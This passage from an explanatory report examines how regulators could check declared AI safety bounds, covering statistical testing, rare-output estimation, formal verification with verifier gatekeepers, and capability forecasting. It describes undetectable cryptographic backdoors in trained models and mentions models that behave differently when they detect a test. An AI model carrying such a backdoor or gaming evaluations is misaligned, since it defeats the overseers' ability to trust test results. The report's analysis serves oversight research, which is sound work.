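Ladkin insists that an assessor must show that certain conditions hold before using these calculations. Test inputs must have the same distribution as inputs in later use, and the record must include every failure. Earlier runs must not affect later ones, and operating conditions must stay the same. Each of these conditions is hard to meet with language models.

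A test on ordinary traffic measures an average breach rate. If a prompt x makes up a share D(x) of the traffic and causes a breach with probability p(x), the average is the sum of D(x) × p(x) over all prompts. If one prompt makes up a billionth of the traffic and always causes a breach, it adds only a billionth to the average, and 300 million trials would more likely than not miss it. But if an attacker finds that prompt and sends nothing else, D(x) and the breach rate are both one. More trials on ordinary traffic cannot measure the attacker's breach rate, because they sample a different distribution.

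This can happen by accident too. Ladkin describes software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in past use but occurs now and then in a new application, years of operation without failure can't be used to predict how reliable the software will be there. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a jammer.

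Testing every possible input would remove the dependence on a distribution. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, estimated that a computer with 32 cores could do this within a day for a program that takes three small whole numbers and three yes-or-no settings. This is infeasible for a language model. Even a toy model with a vocabulary of about 48,000 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that such models process, has more than two billion possible two-token prompts.

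Trials can also easily fail to be independent. A developer that runs the model 300 times on one simulated office network has 300 trials for that network, but has sampled only one of the many networks an attacker might meet. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how AI developers reported zero or near-zero results in one document each. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the formula. A 0 per cent reported without the number of trials is even worse, because readers can't tell whether it is exact or rounded.

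For an attack with several steps, the number of tries matters as much as the chance of success on each. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) concludes that a clean record bounds the risk of a whole campaign only if combined with a model of what happens after a failed try. If a wrong password locks the model out, each campaign gets only one try, but if the model can keep starting again, a 1 per cent success rate per try gives it about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 300 tries.

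Software can also carry state over from one run to the next. Daniels and Tudor describe a program whose counter overflows on the 65,536th run, so it passes 65,535 tests and then fails. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each gives no evidence about the second hour. Similarly, testing an AI agent only in short, fresh sessions doesn't show how it will behave after it has kept notes or worked on a task for days.

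The system must also stay the same. Daniels and Tudor hold that any change to the software restarts the count, unless engineers can justify keeping the earlier data. AI developers update their models frequently, so the count would often go back to zero. Repeated testing can also produce a pass by luck. A model that succeeds at the attack 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of a clean record over 300 attempts, so a developer that tests 20 slightly different versions, all equally capable, should expect about one to pass.

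Even with a single version, the rule of three assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. If the tester checks after every trial and stops when the result looks good, the actual confidence is lower than stated. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this with a running upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. With high probability, the true chance never rises above that bound, so the tester can stop as soon as the bound falls below a chosen threshold. The guarantee covers inputs from the same distribution as the test.

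Finally, the tester has to recognise a breach. This is fairly easy in the network example, where the model either copies the protected file or doesn't. It is much harder if the declared bound is that a model never gives useful help to a criminal, because someone must judge each answer. If the grader catches only half the breaches at random, a clean record of n trials supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. The record supports no bound on any type of breach that the grader always misses. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test also breaks the assumption about real use.

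### Estimating breaches too rare to observe

Some researchers try to estimate failure rates that are too low for ordinary sampling to measure. Jones and colleagues use how often a prompt produces a harmful answer, not just whether it does. If a tester sends the same prompt 100 times and gets two harmful answers, the prompt's *elicitation probability* is about 2 per cent. A thousand prompts may all score low, but the highest scores among them give some indication of how high the top score would be among 90,000.

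The forecasting method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest. It then fits a straight line relating each of these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high, and extends the line to rarer prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reason to expect such a line if the scores have a suitable kind of tail.

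The researchers tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, an AI model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions, and the researchers calculated the probability that several versions of Anthropic's model Claude would give a specific harmful answer. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. On average the forecast was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250. The main method came within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72 per cent of cases. Forecasts that are too low can lead to a system being wrongly cleared. The main method's forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

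The method did better in a smaller experiment closer to real use, in which the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. These are good results for such small samples, but a regulator who relied on the forecasts would still need a large safety margin, because the first experiment showed how far off they can be.

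Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, and always to prompts from the same source. They did not study attackers who adjust their prompts to the model, and they warn that a fit to ten points depends heavily on which prompts are in the sample. For an inability claim, there may also be no line to fit, because if the network model fails every attempt under every prompt, all the estimated elicitation probabilities are zero.

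Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often small language models would choose a particular rare output when given inputs from an exactly specified distribution. One method, *importance sampling*, searches for inputs that trigger the output and then corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. The other, *activation extrapolation*, fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the model that determine its choice, and estimates the chance of the rare output from that. Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling.

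*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up, makes that ranking less secure. It used the same benchmark, with models of one, two and four layers and outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The true probabilities were known from about four billion random inputs for each distribution. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced the output, and so estimated a probability of zero. The earlier comparison corrected for such zeros using the true probabilities, which a developer testing a real model would not have. The main form of activation extrapolation avoided the zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs.

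Parulekar and Liu propose a method that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. A chance of one in a billion is the same as nine successive chances of one in ten, each of which is easy to measure. They apply this to the model's internal numbers, moving step by step towards values that produce the rare output. The estimates had less bias than those from activation extrapolation but varied more from one output to another, and some were far too low. The new method usually scored better when low and high estimates were penalised about equally. Activation extrapolation scored better when low estimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate. A regulator who worries more about wrongly clearing a system than wrongly flagging one would therefore have reason to choose activation extrapolation, even though it is less accurate.

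*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) deals with longer answers. It keeps the question fixed and alters the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common. It then weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Parulekar and Liu say this approach is substantially more efficient than ordinary sampling.

An estimate can still take a lot of computation. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) compares its own method with one that evaluated 128,000 generated texts for a single estimate. The event was only the appearance of a certain token in the output, which is far simpler to produce and check than a completed network attack.

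## Mathematical proof and its assumptions

A *formal proof* establishes that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, whereas statistical tests only sample a system's behaviour. The proof relies on a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, so its conclusion applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate.

Proofs are also practical for a regulator to check. The developer may need years to find one, but a computer can check it quickly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. Because the regulator can check the proof itself, it doesn't need to trust the person or program that found it.

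### Verified software and verified networks

The best-known verified program of this kind is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may use. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what a mathematical specification allows. This rules out entire classes of bugs, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. They assumed that the compiler, some hand-written low-level code and the hardware all worked correctly.

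Ammann also reports in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, one of them a manned helicopter, in a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs took for granted.

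In the network example, such a proof would suit a containment claim. The developer could run the simulated office network inside one compartment of a verified kernel. If the compartment is set up correctly, no program inside it, including any the model creates, can write to memory outside it without permission. The model's skill matters only if the model can exploit one of the proof's assumptions.

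Proofs about neural networks themselves are much narrower. A verifier starts with a trained network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can take over those inputs, then checks whether every possible output has the property. If the ranges are too wide to tell, it splits the problem into cases, such as one where a particular neuron is on and one where it is off. With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, which is why much of the research goes into avoiding splits.

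The benchmarks in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition give an idea of the scale at which such proofs are attempted. One of them, ACAS Xu, is a family of 45 networks with 300 neurons each, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. A typical property to prove is that the network never reports no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. By 2022 the benchmarks also included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The property to prove for VGG-16 was only that slight changes to some pixels of a particular image would not change its label.

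An inability claim is hard to prove for reasons besides the model's size. Each ACAS Xu neural network takes five numbers as input, and the property to be proved is a simple comparison between its outputs. Whether a model completes the network attack, however, depends on how a cluster of machines responds to perhaps hundreds of commands. The proof would also have to cover every harness and every course of further training that the claim includes.

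### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose putting the proof around the AI system instead. They call this family of approaches *guaranteed safe AI*, and it has three parts:

| Part | What it does | In the network example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically what effects the AI's outputs would have | How each machine responds to each command |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The protected file never leaves its server |
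| Verifier | Proves, or bounds the probability, that the specification holds according to the world model | Checks proposed commands before they run |

The AI can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them. The guarantee therefore supports a behaviour or containment claim about the whole assembly, but not an inability claim about the model, since anyone who stole the weights could run them without the verifier.

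Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give. The scale for world models runs from having no model, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers run from Level 0 to Level 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. At Level 9, the verifier gives an upper limit on the chance of failure, and that limit is certain to be correct if the world model is correct. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need at least Level 8, where a search would eventually cover every case and the tester knows at any moment how much remains.

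They also give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 37 per cent chance of safety. This is one reason to verify short periods of operation and shut the system down unless a new proof arrives in time.

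Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding an attempt to build such systems since 2024. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, in which AI would help people build a *gatekeeper* that would let an autonomous agent operate only within limits covered by a proof. Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate this in a narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, and hoped the result would help persuade the world to use powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees.

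The programme has since cancelled the strand that was to develop the machine learning for this workflow. ARIA (2025) explained that it would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants, because it now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway. Ammann, who directs the programme, said that by May 2026 it had moved £18 million from that strand to tools for modelling and proof. She also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, so its immediate work is closer to seL4 than to a guarantee about a general-purpose model.

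### A bound on harm when the true theory is unknown

A gatekeeper has to judge actions even when nobody knows which world model is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive a way to do this. The system keeps a collection of theories about how the world works, each with a prior weight. For any proposed action, each theory gives a probability of harm. As data D arrive, Bayes' rule updates the weight of each theory τ:

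P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

Averaging the theories' predictions could be dangerous, because a true theory that predicts harm might have little weight and be outvoted. Bengio and colleagues instead use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories by current weight and make a shortlist. A theory is on it if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. Let τ* be the true theory and δ the chance of error that the designer will accept. If

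α < δ × P(τ*)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the shortlist however long the system runs. The true probability of harm is then no higher than the highest one predicted by any theory on the shortlist.

The proof works because data that come from τ* seldom lower its weight by much. The inverse of its weight, 1 ÷ P(τ* | D), does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If it never grows that much, the weight of τ* stays above δ times its starting value, which is enough to keep τ* on the shortlist.

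This holds only if the true theory is in the collection and starts with a weight above zero. The collection can be infinite, but it must be countable, meaning that its theories could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. To choose α, the designer needs some idea of the true theory's starting weight. If that weight is one millionth and the designer accepts a 1 per cent chance of error, α must be below one in 100 million. Theories with almost no support then stay on the shortlist, and some may predict harm from harmless actions. A simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed distribution needs no α, but it holds only after enough data, and the theorem gives no figure for that amount.

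Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which exploded if a reward was too high. With α near zero, the guard blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near one, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guard did about as well as simple averaging. The condition on the prior was easy to meet in this test because the truth was always one of 1,024 possibilities with equal starting weight.

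An unsigned draft, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that nobody can independently check the condition on the prior. For a system that operates in the open world, confirming that the collection of theories contains the true one amounts to confirming that the system's world model is adequate, which was the original problem. Bengio and colleagues offer a partial fallback for when the true theory is missing. If the data are independent, the weight converges on the theories closest to the truth. But the closest theory overall may still be wrong about a rare disaster, so this does not restore the bound on harm.

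### The dispute over world models and specifications

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues more broadly that the proof is the easy part. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This gave them a guarantee about bugs in the program, but not about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect verification would leave about four fifths of that risk.

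The gap is wider for the harms people fear most from AI. Dalrymple and colleagues give as one example a system that verifies that the risk of harmful use of any given genetic sequence stays below a set bound. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating an entire human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said the biology alone would take something like a thousand years of progress.

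Specifications are also hard to write. A developer who wants to prove that a chatbot never spreads misinformation must first define misinformation, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague, and add that a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. AI may make writing specifications relatively more important. Ammann expects that as the search for proofs scales up, trust in them will depend mostly on their specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

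Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a *sound overapproximation*, which may be vague but never excludes anything that can really happen. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. She also objects to the choice between certainty and mere estimates, since a proof can establish that the chance of a failure is at most 1 per cent. If the world departs from the model, a monitor can switch to a more cautious backup system.

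A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that overapproximations could be both sound and informative. That is too sweeping, because engineers use such models for simple systems, but the concern is reasonable. A model of the office network in which any command might have any effect is never wrong, but the verifier would have to reject almost everything. Vaguer world models produce more false alarms. The commenter also thought monitoring would be pointless if people believed the guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can reveal when that model is wrong, though it must do so before any irreversible harm, such as the theft of a file.

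Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. But the AI might have such a model in its weights without anyone being able to write it down in a form an auditor could check. Their better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

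The critics' case is weaker when the proof covers a narrow target. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in a set place or for a set time. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. A regulator could reasonably ask for such proof where the declared bound concerns a lock, a chip or a compartment, but asking for proof that a general-purpose model is harmless would, for now, amount to banning such models.

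### Two impossibility results

Some people doubt that proof can work even in principle. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either every program has or no program has.

To see why, suppose someone had a perfect detector of programs that attack networks. Take any harmless program Q, and write a new program that runs Q and then launches an attack. The new program attacks only if Q finishes, so the detector would reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

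The theorem doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs, as seL4 shows. A regulator can require a proof with each application and reject any system that lacks one. If the assumptions hold, this rule never produces a false clearance, but it produces a false alarm whenever a claim is true and nobody can find the proof. The theorem also doesn't cover a single reply from a language model with fixed limits on input and output, because a computer could in principle, though not in practice, try every input.

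Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* draws on incomputability and other limits to argue that complete control of AI, defined as full predictability of its actions and total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable. A declared bound usually requires much less. The developer of the network model only needs to show that none of the model's commands lets the file out, not to predict every command.

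The other result comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that whoever trains a classifier can hide a *backdoor* in it, so that anyone with a secret key can change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. In one version, the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a valid digital signature, which nobody can feasibly forge without the key. If standard cryptography is secure, no efficient test of inputs and outputs can distinguish this model from one without a backdoor. For some restricted types of model, a backdoor can be hidden even from an inspector who can read all the weights.

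The result concerns deliberate tampering and doesn't show that ordinary training produces such behaviour by accident. It matters for bound claims because a developer has an interest in passing the test, and an employee or supplier may have other reasons to tamper. A model with the backdoor would be just as likely to produce a million clean trials as one without it. A valid proof that the backdoor is absent can exist only for a model without it, so a proof would provide evidence that no number of such trials could. However, failing to find a proof would not show which model the inspector had.

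### The chance that the argument is flawed

Any very small probability of failure comes from an argument, and the argument itself may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered this problem for risks such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

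Suppose a developer argues that the chance of its network model breaching the declared bound in a given year is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk of a breach is 1 per cent. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the figure in the argument. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so lowering the argument's figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. The one in a thousand and the 1 per cent are both judgements, and the formula doesn't help anyone make them.

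Machine checking makes an error in the deduction very unlikely, but the argument also depends on the world model, the specification and the claim that the proof describes the system in use. Reviewers can look for specific doubts about these and resolve them. But to reduce the risk from flaws to one in a billion, they would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to one in ten million, which is hard to imagine for a model of anything as complicated as an office full of people. It may be easier to make a flaw less likely to lead to harm. If a separate safeguard, such as an unplugged cable, reduced that likelihood from 1 per cent to one in 10,000, the total risk would fall to about one in ten million.

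## Predicting a model's capabilities before it is trained

A developer that must justify a declared bound before training has no model to test. Aguirre asks for guarantees at that stage from developers of the most capable systems, and early drafts of California's SB 1047 let a developer make its own determination before training. The developer can still base a containment claim on facts about the machines that will hold the model, but for an inability claim it has to predict the model's abilities from smaller models, other people's models or expert judgement.

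### From compute to loss

The most reliable of these predictions concerns *loss*, the quantity that training reduces. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers also quote *perplexity*, which is e raised to the loss. A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among seven or eight equally likely tokens.

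A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that relates loss to the resources used in training. If C is compute, a common form is

L(C) = aC^b + c

Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is partly unpredictable. If b is −0.15, using ten times the compute reduces the loss above c by about 29 per cent, and using a thousand times as much reduces it by about 65 per cent.

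Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, start from a more detailed form, which separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Compute is proportional to N × D, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. If the developer chooses N and D to minimize the loss, the loss above E falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which matches the first formula. When α and β are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, as in the example.

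OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. Shortly after training started, and without using any partial results, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It did this by fitting a scaling law to models trained in the same way with up to 10,000 times less compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

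Fitting such a law to small runs requires careful tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on a model of 268 million. No law was visible when the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings (such as the learning rate) at each size. A rough one appeared with 64 combinations, and an accurate one required 256. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. A regulator who receives a forecast would therefore also need records of how thoroughly the developer tuned the small runs.

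### From loss to success on a task

Declared bounds concern what a model can do, not its loss. The developer in the network example therefore has to predict the chance that the model completes the attack, either from a predicted loss or directly from compute, and this is much less reliable than predicting loss.

OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using only information from before the training run. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Several smaller models had solved the problems in this group often enough for OpenAI to estimate their success rates. The report also mentions Hindsight Neglect, a task of judging whether a bet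 was wise given its odds, regardless of its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The network attack probably resembles the 15 problems that OpenAI left out. If small models never complete it, their success rates are all zero, and there is no trend to extrapolate to a larger model.

Wei and colleagues had drawn attention to this difficulty in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did much better, and they called such abilities *emergent*. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric often creates the jump. Suppose the attack has 20 steps, and the model completes each one with the same probability, independently of the others:

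| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

Evaluators who score only completed attacks see almost no success and then a sudden jump, while those who score each step see steady improvement and get some warning. This is a good reason to record partial progress, but the declared bound concerns the whole attack, and small errors in the forecast for each step compound. If the forecast success rate for each step of a 20-step attack is 95 per cent and the true rate is 97, the chance of completing the attack is 54 per cent instead of 36. The steps are also unlikely to be equally hard. A model might do 19 of them almost perfectly and always fail the other one until some change in training supplies the missing skill.

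Some jumps remain even with a better metric. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite later research in which some gains stayed "stubbornly emergent". Even scores on ordinary multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace the problem to the probability that a model assigns to the wrong answers. The probability of the right answer may rise smoothly with scale, but if the probability of a wrong answer rises too, the score hardly changes until one overtakes the other.

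### How often task forecasts hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho checked whether such cases are exceptions by reanalysing data from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that task performance follows a simple curve when plotted against loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, showed no trend, were too scattered to fit a curve, or improved suddenly.

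The trends also depended on details that might seem harmless. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure their loss on a common text. For one reading-comprehension task, which of two training sets looked better depended on whether that text was ordinary web pages or program code. For ten tasks, Lourie, Hu and Cho could compare the Gadre data with a second study that used several of the same training sets. Three of them behaved differently. On a test of common-sense questions, for instance, scores rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, perhaps because the number of answer choices differed.

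The 39 per cent figure comes from one project's models and benchmarks, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better methods may yet make task forecasts routine. But the figure does rule out assuming that a scaling law will hold for a new task. A developer would have to show that the law holds for its own task and training method, which for the network attack requires models that sometimes succeed.

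A forecast's accuracy also depends on how far it extrapolates. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts of how often models solve problems that require a written answer. For the models and benchmark it examined, forecasts were useful when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. When the fit used only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. GPT-4's loss forecast extrapolated up to a hundred times further, which gives some idea of how much easier loss is to predict.

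Two methods from 2026 improve on these curves. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast a model's scores from its record so far. They used data from 144 training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted later scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, even though the researchers had given that curve the true future loss. It also correctly predicted which of two runs would end up better on a task 77 per cent of the time. A regulator could use a method like this to decide whether a run should continue, but it can't support a bound before training because it needs data from the first fifth of the run. The tasks were also classification tests, which are very different from operating a computer.

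The other method can be used even when small models never succeed at a task. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, feed a model an expert's written solution and record, token by token, how close the model's predictions come to what the expert wrote. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial step once it has been given the steps before it. Combinations of these measurements ranked 18 models on difficult reasoning tests with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be the correct order. Ranking by loss on general web text gave a correlation of only 0.36.

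Patel and colleagues also used the measurements to extrapolate over an 18-fold increase in compute. On ten simpler tests, their forecasts were off by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. However, their forecasts were the best of the three on only five of the ten tests, and all ten involved checkpoints from a single run of one 7-billion-parameter model. It is not yet known whether the method works from small models to large ones, or for tasks in which a model acts on its surroundings. A developer could easily try it on the network attack, using the log of a successful human attack as the expert's solution. Small models might then show a smooth trend even where their success rates are all zero. The developer would still not know how far the trend must rise before attacks begin to succeed, unless another model had already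 succeeded.

### Equal loss and equal ability

Forecasting a model's capabilities would be simpler if its loss determined them. *Small-Scale Experiments* assumes that models pretrained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity, whatever their size, design or training settings. It calls this working assumption perplexity-capability correspondence. The main evidence comes from earlier work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025). *Small-Scale Experiments* adds a check on a few easy tasks, in which small models of two designs followed the same trend.

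Other findings appear to conflict with the correspondence between loss and capability. Loss was a poor guide to what Patel and colleagues' 18 models could do, but those models came from six families with different data and different later training, so that result is compatible with the correspondence. Patel and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Liu and colleagues that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in what they do well, which may not be compatible with it. Hu and colleagues give a plausible reason for such differences, which is that an average conceals which tokens a model predicts well. Of two models with the same average loss, one might be better at routine prose and the other at code.

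The correspondence between loss and abilities holds only if the data stays fixed, which limits its use to a regulator. Developers change their data from one model to the next, often to improve abilities that a bound might cover, such as programming. Even with fixed data, the correspondence would only let a developer transfer test results between models with the same loss. A new frontier model usually has a lower loss than any model before it, so there are no results to transfer. The paper claims only that researchers can use loss to compare designs, even when they can't tell in advance what abilities a given loss will bring.

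### Two curves through the same points

Extrapolation is difficult even under ideal conditions. Suppose the developer's small models do sometimes complete the network attack. The developer trains three of them, with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and plans a model with 100,000. Two curves for the success rate seem reasonable. In both, the rate at first roughly quadruples with every tenfold increase in compute. Curve A levels off at 5 per cent, perhaps because models of this type nearly always fail at one stage of the attack, while curve B levels off at 90 per cent.

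| Compute | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.19% | 0.20% |
| 100 | 0.69% | 0.79% |
| 100,000 (target) | 4.6% | 33% |

If the developer runs each small model 1,000 times, curve A predicts about seven successes for the largest and curve B about eight. Chance alone would move that count by about three, so the data fit both curves equally well. If the declared bound is a success rate of 10 per cent, the planned model satisfies it on one curve and exceeds it threefold on the other. The developer would need nearly 30,000 attempts with the largest small model to tell the curves apart, and even then would have chosen between only two of many possible shapes.

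*Small-Scale Experiments* reports the same effect for loss. The researchers fitted the law several times to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fits agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it. There, the forecast depends increasingly on the irreducible loss, which small runs hardly constrain.

### What a bound needs beyond a good forecast

A forecast estimates the middle of the range of possible outcomes, so even an excellent one can be too low half the time. A bound requires an upper limit that the finished model will very probably not exceed. It also requires some evidence of *coverage*, the statistical term for how often limits produced in the same way have held for models that were not used to set them.

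Hu and colleagues report that their forecaster's ranges were meant to contain the true score 80 per cent of the time and did so 77.6 per cent of the time. This is good calibration, but it doesn't show how many of the misses were above the range. If the misses were evenly split, about 11 per cent of all scores were above it, and if all the misses were high, about 22 per cent were. Whether the figure is 11 or 22 per cent matters far more to a regulator than the average error.

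Hu and colleagues suggest adding *conformal prediction*, which uses past forecasting errors to calculate a safety margin with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a developer has forecast 19 earlier models in the same way and recorded how far each one exceeded its forecast. If it adds the largest excess to the new forecast, the new model has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the total. This assumes that the new model is no more likely than the earlier ones to exceed its forecast by the most, which is doubtful if it is larger than all of them. A 1 in 100 chance would require 99 earlier models, and few developers have trained that many comparable ones.

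*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates a *capability boundary*, the closest thing to an upper limit in the recent literature. For each amount of pretraining compute, the boundary is the score that 98 per cent of models stay below, after whatever further training people have given them. The estimates are based on scores for about 7,000 openly available models on six benchmarks. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems.

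They fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. That is accurate enough for planning a training budget but less reassuring for enforcing a bound, because a two-point shortfall would double the share of models exceeding the limit, from 2 to 4 per cent. The check also covered only amounts of compute that both periods had in common, so it shows that the boundary holds for new models of familiar size, but not whether it holds for larger ones.

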